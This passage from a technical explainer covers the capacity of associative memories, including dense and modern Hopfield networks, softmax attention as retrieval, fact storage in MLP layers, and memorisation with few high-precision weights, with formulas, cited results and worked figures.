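κ = φ(z)/r

in units of the typical wrong score, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability r. Gardner's formula then gives the critical load, the largest N/d² that the criterion allows, which is the 0.12 quoted earlier for r = 1%. In simulations at d = 400, the transition closely followed the predicted curve over a range of list lengths.

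The guarantee is conservative because exceeding an average is harder than exceeding the lowest score in it. At the critical load for the top 1%, the theory predicts that nearly every correct answer will rank in the top 0.4%. With d = 1,000 and 123,000 facts, this narrows the list from 1,230 candidates to about 470. Barnfield and colleagues' approximation for the outer-product rule predicts that an outer-product matrix with the same load would place only about 70% of its correct answers in the top 1%. Its median correct answer would rank about 270th, higher than the trained matrix's, but many others would rank far lower.

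As N grows, the list still grows in proportion. Barnfield and colleagues leave open the case between this and top-1 retrieval, in which the list is a shrinking fraction of all the answers. That case would apply if a later layer could handle only ten candidates.

### What random embeddings leave out

Giorlandino and colleagues' result on stretched embeddings holds only if the embeddings fill all d dimensions. If the keys fill only half of them, half of W has no effect on the scores. The result also doesn't cover clusters of near-duplicate keys, and Barnfield and colleagues list embeddings beyond the uniform Gaussian case as an open problem.

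The theory also assumes that keys and values are drawn independently, so the facts have no pattern to exploit. If every value were instead the same fixed rotation of its key, one matrix could store any number of facts exactly, because it would only have to store the rotation. The threshold applies to arbitrary facts, and facts that follow a pattern can take up much less room.

The limits also allow the entries of W unlimited precision, while real weights have a few bits each. Nichani and colleagues proved that a rounded version of the outer-product matrix still stores order d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, with a number of bits per weight that grows at most like a power of log N. That result doesn't establish how much of the sharper constant would remain after rounding. Finally, top-1 retrieval counts every fact equally, whereas a language model has to retrieve some facts far more often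 than others.

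## Can an associative memory store exponentially many patterns, and at what cost?

The limits described so far apply to memories in which every stored pair adds to the output in proportion to its overlap with the query. Crosstalk matters less if close matches count disproportionately more than distant ones. Memories that do this are called dense associative memories or modern Hopfield networks. In some, the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the dimension d, but the number of stored weights then grows exponentially too.

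### Replacing the square with a steeper function

Hopfield's network has d neurons, which here take the values +1 and −1. Let s be its current state and x₁, …, x_N the stored patterns. With outer-product weights, the energy is a sum of squared overlaps between the state and each pattern:

E(s) = −½[(x₁ · s)² + … + (x_N · s)²]

An overlap equals d if the state matches the pattern exactly, and is typically about √d in size if the two are unrelated. With 100 neurons, the matching pattern contributes 10,000 to the sum and an unrelated one contributes about 100, so a hundred unrelated patterns together contribute about as much as the match.

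Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a steeper function F:

E(s) = −[F(x₁ · s) + … + F(x_N · s)]

If F is the fourth power, the match contributes 100 million and an unrelated pattern contributes about 30,000 on average, so it now takes more than 3,000 unrelated patterns to equal the match. Each update lowers the energy, as in the original network.

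The capacity depends on how much the energy changes when one neuron flips. Suppose the network is in the state x₁ and F(z) = z^n. Flipping a neuron reduces the overlap with x₁ from d to d − 2, which raises the energy by

d^n − (d − 2)^n ≈ 2n d^(n−1)

For an unrelated pattern with overlap z, the same flip changes the energy by about 2n z^(n−1), up or down. N such changes add up to noise of typical size

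2n √(C N d^(n−1)), with C = 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3)

The factor C is 1 for n = 2, 3 for n = 3 and 15 for n = 4. It grows because higher powers amplify occasional large overlaps more. The signal-to-noise ratio is √(d^(n−1) / CN), so N can grow in proportion to d^(n−1) without causing more errors.

If 0.5% of the neurons may be unstable, the estimated capacity is the familiar 0.14d patterns for n = 2, about 0.05d² for n = 3 and about 0.01d³ for n = 4. A typical pattern is stable in every neuron only if N stays below d^(n−1) / (2C log d). Krotov and Hopfield's derivation treats the noise as Gaussian, but *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) proved the formula for error-free storage in a closely related network.

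At ordinary sizes, capacity appears to grow slightly faster than predicted. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) describes simulations of the n = 3 network started from patterns with 15% of their entries corrupted. The number of patterns the network could reliably store rose from 450 at d = 100 to 16,915 at d = 500, which fits growth as d^2.23 rather than d². The ratio N/d² rose from 0.045 to 0.068, still below its theoretical limit of about 0.089, so the extra 0.23 in the exponent probably arises because the ratio is still approaching that limit at these sizes.

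### From powers to an exponential

Demircigil and colleagues also analysed F(z) = e^z. One wrong neuron then reduces the matching pattern's contribution by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The main threat is a rare pattern that happens to lie very close to the query. The chance that a random pattern has an overlap of at least zd with a given state is about exp(−d I(z)), where

I(z) = ½[(1 + z) log(1 + z) + (1 − z) log(1 − z)]

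If a fraction ρ of the query's entries is wrong, its overlap with the correct pattern is (1 − 2ρ)d. Another pattern can cause an error only by coming about as close. With N possible targets and N competitors for each, there are about N² opportunities for this to happen, so N² exp(−d I(1 − 2ρ)) must be small. This gives the condition in the theorem:

N < exp(d I(1 − 2ρ)/2)

Below this limit, updating each neuron once restores any stored pattern from a randomly corrupted copy, with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

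The limit for perfect cues is 2^(d/2) patterns, which is roughly where random patterns of d bits start to include identical or nearly identical pairs. The limit drops to about exp(0.18d) if 10% of the cue's entries are wrong, and to exp(0.065d) if 25% are.

This trade-off reconciles two descriptions of the model that seem to conflict. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a tutorial, says the exponential model has large basins of attraction, so it can recover a pattern from a badly damaged cue. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, write that the radius of attraction vanishes. It does vanish at 2^(d/2) patterns, but if the number of patterns grows at any smaller exponential rate, the network can correct some fixed fraction of errors.

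### Retrieval by softmax attention

Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential model to patterns and states with real-valued entries. They took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials and added a term that stops the state from growing without limit:

E(s) = −(1/β) log[exp(β x₁ · s) + … + exp(β x_N · s)] + ½|s|² + constant

The number β controls how strongly the closest pattern dominates. The derivative of this energy with respect to s is

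s − (p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N), with pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ · s) / [exp(β x₁ · s) + … + exp(β x_N · s)]

The weights pᵢ are positive and sum to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this way of turning scores into weights softmax. The derivative is zero when the state equals the weighted average of the patterns, which suggests the update

s_new = p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N

This is also one step of gradient descent with step size 1.

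An attention layer performs the same calculation as the Hopfield update. It takes the dot product of a query with every key, divides by √d, applies softmax and uses the resulting weights to average the values. The query corresponds to s, the keys to the patterns and 1/√d to β. The main difference is that a transformer averages separate value vectors, one for each key, whereas the Hopfield update averages the keys themselves.

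When d = 64, β = 1/8. If the keys have entries of ±1, a query identical to one of them has an overlap of 64 with it and an unnormalised weight of e⁸, or about 2,981. An unrelated key typically has an overlap of about 8 or −8, and its average weight is about 1.65. Among 100 unrelated keys, the matching key gets about 95% of the attention. Among 1,800, it gets half, and the output is an even mixture of the right answer and the average of the other stored values.

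How well retrieval works in general depends on what Ramsauer and colleagues call the separation of a pattern, its overlap with itself minus its largest overlap with any other pattern:

Δᵢ = xᵢ · xᵢ − max over j ≠ i of (xᵢ · xⱼ)

For a query close enough to xᵢ, the error after one update is at most proportional to N exp(−βΔᵢ), so the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the separation Δᵢ. For random patterns on a sphere, the network can provably store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) patterns with probability 1 − p, where c depends on β and on the patterns' length.

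That guarantee is weak at the paper's example sizes. With β = 1, p = 0.001 and patterns of length √74 in 75 dimensions, c is 1.37, and the formula guarantees storage of about 11 patterns. With patterns of length 3√19 in 20 dimensions, it guarantees about 7.

When several patterns lie close together, the update settles on their average. If no pattern is well separated from the rest, it settles near the average of them all. Even a well-separated pattern is retrieved with a slight error, because softmax gives every other pattern some weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) replaces softmax with functions that can assign a weight of exactly zero, which allows exact retrieval and keeps the exponential capacity.

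### Where retrieval fails

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate the actual limits for this energy. They set the number of patterns to N = exp(αd) and compare the matching pattern's exponential term with the sum of all the others. Both grow exponentially with d, so in a large network the larger one dominates. As α rises past a threshold, retrieval of a given pattern changes abruptly from nearly certain to nearly impossible.

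For random patterns of length √d at β = 1, their formula gives a threshold of about exp(0.62d), compared with about exp(0.07d) from the guarantee by Ramsauer and colleagues. Raising β increases the threshold without bound, but the query must then lie ever closer to its target.

Patterns with independent Gaussian entries behave differently because their lengths vary. A short pattern has a small overlap with itself, so a longer one can be retrieved instead. A typical pattern is retrievable when up to exp(d/2) patterns are stored, however large β is. For every pattern to be retrievable, Lucibello and Mézard give a lower bound that levels off at 2^(d/4). They do not prove an exact limit, but their simulations came close to this bound. At d = 64, these formulas give 79 trillion patterns if only a typical one must be retrievable and 65,536 if all must be, which is about a billion times fewer.

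They also considered the scaling that transformers use, with β = 1/√d and patterns of length √d. The capacity then falls from exponential in d to exp(√d), which is about 3,000 for d = 64 and 82,000 for d = 128. Zhong and colleagues' noise-to-signal ratio gives a compatible result, with the dimension needed for reliable attention growing like (log N)². For real attention heads, exp(√d) is not a fixed limit, because a trained transformer can learn longer keys and queries, which has the same effect as a larger β.

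### What the patterns cost

The formulas above count patterns per neuron. Per weight, a network with a cubic F stores about as much as the ordinary Hopfield network. When F is a cube, expanding the energy produces one weight for every triple of neurons, or about d³/6 distinct weights. These hold 0.05d² patterns of d bits each, or about 0.3 bits per weight. The ordinary Hopfield network stores 0.14d patterns in d²/2 weights, which is also about 0.3 bits per weight.

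An exponential has no finite expansion of this kind, so the direct implementation stores the patterns themselves. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, describe a network that does this with ordinary pairwise connections. It has d visible neurons and m hidden ones, and each hidden neuron's connections to the visible layer store one pattern. The network can't store more patterns than it has hidden neurons, so for F(z) = z^n the capacity is on the order of d^(n−1) or m, whichever is smaller. They attribute the higher capacity to the added connections, each of which holds no more information than a connection in the classical network.

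For d = 64 and patterns of ±1, the estimates give:

| Function F | What the network recalls | Patterns N | Stored numbers, N × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | a typical pattern, from a perfect cue | 164 | 10,500 |
| z⁴ | a typical pattern, from a perfect cue | 2,100 | 134,000 |
| e^z | every pattern, with 8 wrong entries in the cue | 25,000 | 1.6 million |
| e^z | every pattern, with 4 wrong entries in the cue | 2.4 million | 155 million |
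| e^z | every pattern, from a perfect cue | 4.3 billion | 275 billion |

The formulas hold for large d, so these are rough figures. Each stored number is a single ±1 entry, so no row exceeds one bit per stored number. The last memory would occupy 34 gigabytes even at one bit per entry, and it would have to compare every query with all 4.3 billion patterns. Lucibello and Mézard acknowledge that evaluating the energy takes an exponential number of operations.

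Specifying N arbitrary patterns of d bits takes at least Nd/2 bits for any N up to 2^(d/2), even if the order of the patterns doesn't matter. If N grows exponentially with d, the number of bits needed must therefore also grow exponentially, whatever the encoding.

A matrix stores key-value facts using fewer numbers per fact than a softmax memory. A 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 entries and, by the top-1 formula, stores about 350 associations, or one per 12 numbers. A softmax memory that keeps a 64-dimensional key and a 64-dimensional value for each fact uses 128 numbers per fact. But the softmax memory can keep adding facts long after the matrix is full, and it returns nearly the whole value vector, while the matrix returns a vector that points only slightly towards the right answer.

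The memory also works with poor cues. Lucibello and Mézard find that when N is far below capacity, a random starting point leads to the right pattern if its cosine similarity with that pattern exceeds √(2 log N / d). For 1,000 patterns in 64 dimensions, this is 0.46, or an angle of about 62 degrees. The threshold is the highest similarity that an unrelated pattern is likely to reach by chance, so the memory does about as well as searching the list for the nearest match.

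This is useful when the data are already available. Ramsauer and colleagues used such layers to classify immune repertoires, which are collections of hundreds of thousands of immune-receptor sequences. Krotov and Hopfield note that the embeddings in this task had only 32 dimensions. A 32 × 32 matrix could store at most about 110 associations.

### Attempts to avoid the cost

In *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features*, Hoover, Chau and colleagues (2024) keep the number of parameters fixed. Their method approximates F(x · s) by a dot product between two longer vectors, one computed from the pattern and one from the state. The pattern vectors can then be summed, so a new memory modifies existing weights instead of adding new ones. They report that the network closely approximates the original energy and dynamics. The counting bound still applies, so the method can't store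 exponentially many arbitrary patterns.

Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026) claim in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* that their network's capacity is exponential in the number of hidden neurons. In the earlier network, one hidden neuron suppresses the rest. In theirs, each hidden neuron switches on or off according to its own threshold, and the visible pattern is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. If there are many more visible than hidden neurons, those vectors are nearly perpendicular and the hidden neurons barely affect one another, so all 2^m combinations of the m hidden neurons' on and off states are stable.

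But the m weight vectors determine all 2^m patterns, because the other patterns are sums of these vectors. The network therefore can't store an arbitrary list of 2^m patterns. It resembles an error-correcting code, in which a short rule defines a huge number of valid messages.

Real images share enough structure for this to be useful. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues trained the network, with 50 hidden neurons and 784 visible ones, on 60,000 handwritten digits and obtained 57,913 distinct stable states. The images contain 47 million pixel values, but the network has only 39,200 weights. It manages with so few by returning recognisable approximations built from 50 shared components. Arbitrary facts, such as who was born in which city, share far less structure.

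### Does this explain factual memory in language models?

Attention is a Hopfield update with exponential capacity, but the patterns it stores are the keys of the tokens in the current text. As Zhong and colleagues point out, the model discards them when it finishes processing that text. Exponential capacity helps a head with 64 or 128 dimensions find one token among thousands, but we can't infer from it how many facts the trained weights contain.

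Attention heads often don't retrieve single items. According to Ramsauer and colleagues, heads in the first layers of the transformers they examined mostly average over the whole input, and heads in higher layers average over subsets of it.

Facts that persist between texts have to be in the weights, and the MLP layers are a natural candidate. An MLP has the same form as a dense associative memory. The rows of its first matrix act as keys, and each hidden neuron adds a value vector to the output. But its nonlinearity is much less steep than an exponential. Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2016 that an energy function that raises overlaps to the power n, and is zero for negative overlaps, corresponds to a hidden layer whose activation function has power n − 1. The standard activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, therefore corresponds to n =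 2, as in the classical Hopfield energy. Zhong and colleagues find that this function only halves the noise-to-signal ratio of a linear memory, from N/d to N/(2d).

The steepness also affects what each neuron learns. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. At n = 2 and 3, the neurons learned fragments that several digits could share, while at n = 20 and 30, many learned whole digits. A layer with a steep function tends to keep each item in its own neuron, as the exponential memory does, but a layer with an ordinary activation function spreads items over many neurons.

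One neuron per fact would also waste most of a language model's parameters. An MLP layer with GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions and four times as many hidden neurons would store 49,152 facts, using 24,576 parameters for each. At the measured rate of about 2 bits per parameter, 24,576 parameters can store about 49,000 bits, or about 3,000 facts of 16 bits each. For an MLP to store facts at anything near that rate, many facts have to share each neuron.

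## How many facts can an MLP layer hold, with and without gating?

When many facts share each neuron, the number of facts an MLP can store grows with its number of weights (proportional to md), not just its number of neurons (m).

Mor Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories in 2021. In a trained language model, they found that the keys (the rows of the first matrix) respond to recognisable patterns in the text. The values (the columns of the second) make particular next tokens more likely. They also found that a layer's output combines many of these memories.

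Storing each fact in its own neuron would take 2d weights per fact, which is wasteful, as the example with GPT-3's dimensions showed. Theoretical constructions instead spread each fact over many neurons.

### Random neurons that compare keys

Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP can store a number of facts nearly proportional to md. A simplified version of their construction works as follows:

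1. Fill the first matrix with random Gaussian numbers. Neuron i then has a random row wᵢ, and a key e gives it the input wᵢ · e.
2. For each fact, apply a polynomial h_k to the neuron's input from that fact's key, and multiply the answer's vector by the result.
3. Add up these vectors over all facts and divide by m. The sum is the neuron's column in the second matrix.

The h_k are Hermite polynomials, which begin with h₁(z) = z and h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2. If w is a random Gaussian vector, the average of h_j(w · e) h_k(w · e′) is zero when j and k differ, and (e · e′)^k when they are equal. Most activation functions can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, so when many neurons contribute, only the part of degree k survives. Up to a constant factor, the output for a query e is approximately

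u₁(e₁ · e)^k + u₂(e₂ · e)^k + … + u_N(e_N · e)^k

This is the outer-product memory with each overlap raised to the power k. A function that measures the similarity of two keys this way is called a kernel. At d = 1,000, unrelated keys typically overlap by about 0.03. Cubing reduces that to about 0.00003 but leaves the matching key's overlap at 1.

The number of facts N has to stay below md, however steep the kernel is, because a layer averages over only m neurons. An unrelated fact therefore gets a random weight of about 1/√m, or 0.016 for m = 4,000, and its answer overlaps with any given candidate by about 1/√d. Over N facts, the noise in one score adds up to about √(N/(md)), which reaches 1 at N = md. Without this noise, the steeper kernel would allow about d^(k+1) facts, as in a dense associative memory.

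The proof requires md to exceed N by a factor that is a power of log N. This guarantee is (log N)¹¹ times worse than the counting bound, according to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). For 46,500 facts, that factor is about 200 billion, so the theorem is too loose to predict the capacity of a real layer. When Nichani and colleagues trained MLPs with the standard activation function, md only had to grow in proportion to N log N.

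### What the nonlinearity adds

A single matrix also needs on the order of N log N weights to store N one-to-one facts, so an MLP's nonlinearity doesn't improve how storage scales with the number of weights. It does let a wider layer store more facts. Without it, the MLP's two matrices multiply out to one d × d matrix, so neurons beyond the first d add no capacity.

Garcia and colleagues trained a gated MLP with d = 256 and m = 512 on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, and it answered 99.98% correctly. By the top-1 formula, one 256 × 256 matrix can hold only about 4,000 facts, or about 6,000 with the conjectured correction for finite size. The MLP has six times as many weights as the matrix, so it stored no more facts per weight, but the matrix can't be made larger while d is 256.

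The nonlinearity also helps when many keys share an answer, as with yes-or-no facts. A linear memory can store only about 2d of these. The simplified construction is limited to about 2m, because it keeps the first matrix random and stores facts only in the second, so the m neurons act as the inputs of a single perceptron.

The full proof avoids this limit by storing the facts in the first matrix. It starts from random weights and makes a tiny change qᵢ to each row wᵢ. This changes the output by

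v₁ σ′(w₁ · e)(q₁ · e) + … + v_m σ′(w_m · e)(q_m · e)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function and vᵢ is neuron i's column in the second matrix. All md entries of the qᵢ can now depend on the facts, and the theorem covers any assignment of answers to keys. In training runs with only 32 possible answers, md grew in proportion to N, without the logarithm.

Each term in this formula multiplies two functions of the same input, as a gated MLP does. An ungated layer can imitate a gated one this way, but only if the changes are tiny and the second matrix magnifies their effect.

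Finally, a nonlinear layer can store facts that depend on a combination of tokens. Suppose attention adds the embeddings of a person and a relation. Alice's birthplace is Paris and her workplace is Rome, while Bob's birthplace is Rome and his workplace is Paris. In a linear memory, Paris's score minus Rome's is the sum of a part that depends on the person and a part that depends on the relation. This difference must be positive for Alice's birthplace and Bob's workplace, and negative for the other two. But the two positive differences have the same sum as the two negative ones, because each pair includes both people and both relations once, so no matrix can store all four facts. In the MLP that Nichani and colleagues construct for this task, the kernel multiplies a power of the subjects' overlap by a power of the relations' overlap, so a stored fact contributes strongly only when both match.

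### Short codes for the answers

Dugan and colleagues eliminated the extra powers of the logarithm by dividing the work between an encoder and a decoder. They assign each answer a code of only L numbers. A gated encoder maps each key to its answer's code, and a linear decoder expands the code to d numbers. This avoids the dN equations that the layer would have to satisfy to output an exact vector of d numbers for each of the N facts.

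Each answer's code is its ideal output vector multiplied by a random L × d matrix. The decoder is the transpose of that matrix, so it turns a code back into a rough copy of the ideal vector. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections approximately preserve dot products, so the correct answer still scores highest if L is on the order of log M.

Gating makes the encoder easy to construct. Suppose each key x has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Setting negative entries to zero leaves only the 1 in position i. Multiplying this vector entry by entry with Ax then keeps only entry i of Ax, which equals Aᵢᵢ − Aᵢⱼ. If Aᵢᵢ is zero and Aᵢⱼ is minus the desired number, the layer returns that number. For d = 1,000, the layer can store an arbitrary number for each of 999,000 keys using about 2 million weights.

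For more general keys, the construction uses a gating matrix of random numbers. The output is then linear in the entries of A, so storing one number for each of N keys means solving N linear equations. With a suitable activation function, these equations have a solution for almost any set of keys once A has at least N entries. Repeating this for all L numbers in the code takes about 2LN weights, which is on the order of N log M.

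### Multiplying two random projections

Garcia and colleagues found a simpler construction that requires no equations to be solved. They fill two m × d matrices, A and G, with random Gaussian numbers and compute

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The last matrix is the sum of the outer products of each answer's vector with φ of its key. There is no separate activation function, because multiplying the two projections already makes the layer nonlinear.

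If a and g are the rows belonging to one neuron, the neuron compares a key k with a query x through the product (a · k)(a · x)(g · k)(g · x). Its average over random rows is (k · x)², so the layer approximates a Hebbian memory with squared overlaps. With keys and answers in random directions, the smallest margin over all facts satisfies

margin ≥ 1 − C √(N log N / (md))

C is an unspecified constant. The 1 comes from the queried fact, and the other term is the usual noise of √(N/(md)), multiplied by √(log N) to cover the worst case. The margin is positive when md exceeds C²N log N. By this formula, guaranteeing a margin of one half takes four times as many weights as guaranteeing one just above zero. Garcia and colleagues also show that, up to logarithmic factors, no comparable kernel with m features can reduce the noise further.

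Replacing d² with md in the Gaussian estimate used earlier for the outer-product rule gives a rough requirement that md be about 8N log N. A layer with d = 1,000 and m = 4,000 would then hold about 46,500 facts in 12 million weights. The best single matrix holds the same number in one million weights. The construction is also limited to about 2m yes-or-no facts, because only its last matrix depends on the facts. The capacity experiments avoided this limit by giving every key its own answer.

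Garcia and colleagues improve the construction using an identity that holds for MLPs in general. If B is an MLP's last matrix and φ(x) is its hidden activity, then for a sample of inputs x₁, …, x_N with outputs y₁, …, y_N,

MLP(z) = (1/N)[y₁K(x₁, z) + … + y_N K(x_N, z)], with K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(z)

The matrix Σ is the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the sample. Multiplying by its inverse, called whitening, removes the correlations between neurons, much as the pseudo-inverse rule removes overlaps between keys. In this sense, every MLP is a Hebbian memory with a whitening step added.

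The identity holds whenever the sample's Σ is invertible, even for an untrained MLP with random weights. Linear regression uses the same algebra to recover a linear function from noiseless data. The identity therefore doesn't show that training stores facts by a Hebbian process.

It works as a design rule, though. Whitening the random features increased capacity, and fitting A and G to the facts by least squares increased it further. The fitted version needed 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. The comparison used a degree-1 Hermite polynomial for that construction, whereas the proof uses degree 4 or higher, so it doesn't test the proven design directly.

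### How the embeddings affect capacity

The best output for an answer isn't always that answer's own vector. If one answer has the vector (1, 0) and another has (2, 0), the output (1, 0) gives the second answer the higher score. The output (−1, 0) selects the first answer, which scores −1 while the second scores −2.

Dugan and colleagues measure how easily answers can be told apart by a quantity they call decodability, ρ. For each answer i, one looks for the output direction u that makes the smallest of the normalised margins

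u · (uᵢ − uⱼ) / |uᵢ − uⱼ|

over all competitors j as large as possible. The value for the worst answer is ρ. It is about 0.7 or higher for nearly perpendicular answers, and lower when answers crowd together. The number of weights in their construction grows as N log M / ρ², so halving ρ quadruples the guaranteed size. In experiments with a fixed number of facts, ρ accounted for over 97% of the variation in the MLP size needed, both for their construction and for trained MLPs. The largest cosine similarity between two answers was a much poorer predictor.

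They conclude that ρ is a property of near-optimal MLPs, but the experiment doesn't support that. They lowered ρ by stretching random embeddings along some directions. Adjusting the MLP's matrices can undo this stretching without adding weights, so the smallest sufficient MLP stays the same size. Trained MLPs nevertheless had to be larger, which suggests that gradient descent has trouble finding the right weights. Whitening the embeddings beforehand made the constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller.

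In the construction by Garcia and colleagues, the number of weights needed grows with the square of a combined penalty. The penalty increases when keys produce similar hidden activity or answers have similar vectors, and increases further when the facts that a query activates by mistake are also the ones whose answers are easiest to confuse.

They also tested embeddings from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, which they collected by recording the inputs and outputs of its middle MLP layer on Wikipedia text. For N such pairs, with N from 512 to 16,384, the number of weights the whitened construction needed grew roughly in proportion to N log N. But these pairs aren't arbitrary facts, since an MLP already computes the mapping between them.

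### Why attention noise requires a margin

Garcia and colleagues found that the keys attention passes to an MLP get noisier as the text contains more irrelevant tokens. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, an explanation for a general audience by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, gives the tolerable error in a key of length 1 as about √(d/(N log N)). Ignoring constants, that is 0.045 for d = 1,000 and N = 46,500 facts.

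If N log N grows in proportion to md, the tolerable error shrinks as 1/√m, so a wider layer filled to capacity needs less noisy queries. This guarantee covers noise in the worst direction, and random noise of the same length should usually be less harmful.

An MLP's tolerance also depends on how it is trained. The MLP mentioned earlier, whose accuracy fell to about 90% inside a transformer, was trained with cross-entropy, which depends only on the answers' relative scores. When Garcia and colleagues trained an MLP of the same size to match the answers' full vectors, the transformer reached 99.8% accuracy.

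Dugan and colleagues found a trade-off between an MLP's capacity and its usability, which they defined as the share of its stored facts that the surrounding transformer could retrieve. Stronger whitening of the embeddings let the MLP store more facts but lowered this share. Whitening stretches the embeddings along directions in which they barely differ, which also magnifies errors in those directions. The MLP's Lipschitz constant measures how strongly a small change in the key can alter the scores, and usability fell as this constant rose. Dugan and colleagues suspect that a high Lipschitz constant makes the surrounding attention layer harder to train. The magnified errors could produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

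To check that a transformer was using its MLP, both groups replaced the MLP with one storing different facts and tested whether the transformer gave the new answers without retraining. For the swap to work, they had to remove a connection that carries information around the attention layer and keep some of the attention matrices fixed. When Garcia and colleagues measured ordinary training accuracy instead, the same MLP sizes supported two to eight times as many facts. They attribute the difference to attention storing some of the facts.

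### Storing the facts in attention instead

Nichani and colleagues prove that attention can even store all the facts. In their task, a text contains one subject, one relation and many noise tokens. Each attention head handles a group of subjects or relations. When one of those tokens appears, the head adds a vector that gives a score of about 1 to every answer associated with it. "France" raises the scores of Paris, the euro and every other stored answer about France, while "capital" raises the scores of all capitals, so only Paris gets both contributions.

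The facts are then stored in the attention layer's value and output matrices, which determine what a head adds after finding a token. The construction assumes that different relations never share answers. It would fail for Alice and Bob, because the person and the relation would each support both Paris and Rome.

With S subjects, R relations and at most D possible answers per relation, the attention-only design needs about (S + R) × max(R, D) parameters, up to logarithmic factors. This is proportional to the number of facts, SR, if there are at least as many relations as answers per relation. But with many subjects, 5 relations and 1,000 possible answers per relation, the design needs about 200 parameters per fact. The MLP design only needs md to be on the order of SR, as long as m also exceeds the number of facts that share any one answer.

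The MLP design still needs an attention layer large enough to recognise every subject and relation, because random embeddings contain nothing that distinguishes a subject from a noise token. Trained embeddings could make this easier by sharing a direction that marks names.

In experiments with 1,024 facts, transformers with fewer attention parameters still reached nearly 100% accuracy if they had more MLP parameters. Across many model shapes, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters.

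### How far the constructions lag behind training

Gradient descent still finds much smaller MLPs than any of these constructions. The comparisons below use random one-to-one facts and random embeddings:

| Construction | Where it was tested | Weights relative to a trained MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues, direct formula | MLP alone | about 20 times |
| Dugan and colleagues, trained encoder and decoder | MLP alone | about 4 times |
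| Garcia and colleagues, fitted by least squares | MLP alone | 6 to 10 times |
| Garcia and colleagues, fitted by least squares | one-layer transformer | up to 3 times |

The constructions therefore reproduce how the size of trained MLPs grows with N, but they leave a large constant factor unexplained. Gating doesn't seem to explain that factor. Dugan and colleagues found that trained MLPs with and without gating needed almost the same number of parameters to be usable inside a transformer. They trained small models until the models succeeded, so the result doesn't show which type learns faster.

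Both groups call their constructions information-theoretically optimal, but this refers to the number of weights, not bits. Garcia and colleagues' construction needs more precision as N grows, and its total bits exceed the bound by an additional logarithmic factor. Dugan and colleagues claim to match the bound in bits only when every key and answer vector has one 1 and one −1.

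## Can a network memorize more facts than it has parameters?

All the MLPs described so far need at least about one weight per fact. But theorists have proved that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. In 2026, researchers also trained a transformer that recalled 11 times as many facts as its attention and MLP layers have parameters. Both results are consistent with the counting bound, because the √N networks use weights with thousands of digits and the transformer stores most of its facts in the embedding table.

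### From one label per weight to √N weights

Cover's result shows that a single neuron can memorize two yes-or-no labels per weight. In 1988, Eric Baum showed that one hidden layer of N/d on/off neurons can memorize any yes-or-no labels for N points in d dimensions, as long as no more than d points lie on the same hyperplane. Any d points then lie on a hyperplane that contains none of the others, so two neurons can enclose exactly those points in a thin slab. Each neuron has d weights, so the network uses about one weight per label.

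In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020), Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues observed that four times as many ReLU neurons (which set negative inputs to zero) can fit arbitrary real numbers instead of yes-or-no labels. A real number can have any number of digits, so a network with precise enough weights can store many bits in each number it fits.

In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir used this precision to reduce the number of parameters to √N, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the keys have limited length and lie some minimum distance apart. The saving requires a condition of this kind, because Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that some sets of N points require at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

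A simplified version of their construction works as follows:

1. Project all the keys onto a line and scale it so that any two keys are at least 2 apart. Rounding a key's position down gives a whole number that identifies the key.
2. Divide the keys, in order, into about √N groups of about √N keys. For each group, write the identifiers one after another as a single long integer u, and the answers in the same order as another integer w. The network has these two integers as weights and selects the pair for the group that contains the query.
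3. Read u piece by piece. When a piece matches the query's identifier, output the corresponding piece of w.

The third step is called bit extraction. A few ReLU neurons can compute a triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it repeatedly gives a zigzag with twice as many teeth each time, and the network uses this zigzag to read successive binary digits of a number. Each digit takes a fixed number of layers, so the network is about √N layers deep, though only 12 neurons wide.

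For the million people in 1,000 cities, there are 1,000 groups of 1,000 people. Each city takes about 10 bits, so each w has about 10,000 bits, and together they have the 10 million bits that the counting bound requires. The proof uses even more bits for the identifiers, about 49 each or 49 million in total, if the keys are vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions and lie at least 1 apart. Rounding every w to 16 significant bits would preserve only one complete city per group.

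### Why the weights need so many bits

Vardi and colleagues also proved that this precision is necessary. Their proof uses the counting bound, adding about 2 log2 P bits for each of the P weights to record which neurons it connects. A network that can memorize any set of N yes-or-no labels with only √N weights therefore needs about √N bits per weight, up to logarithmic factors.

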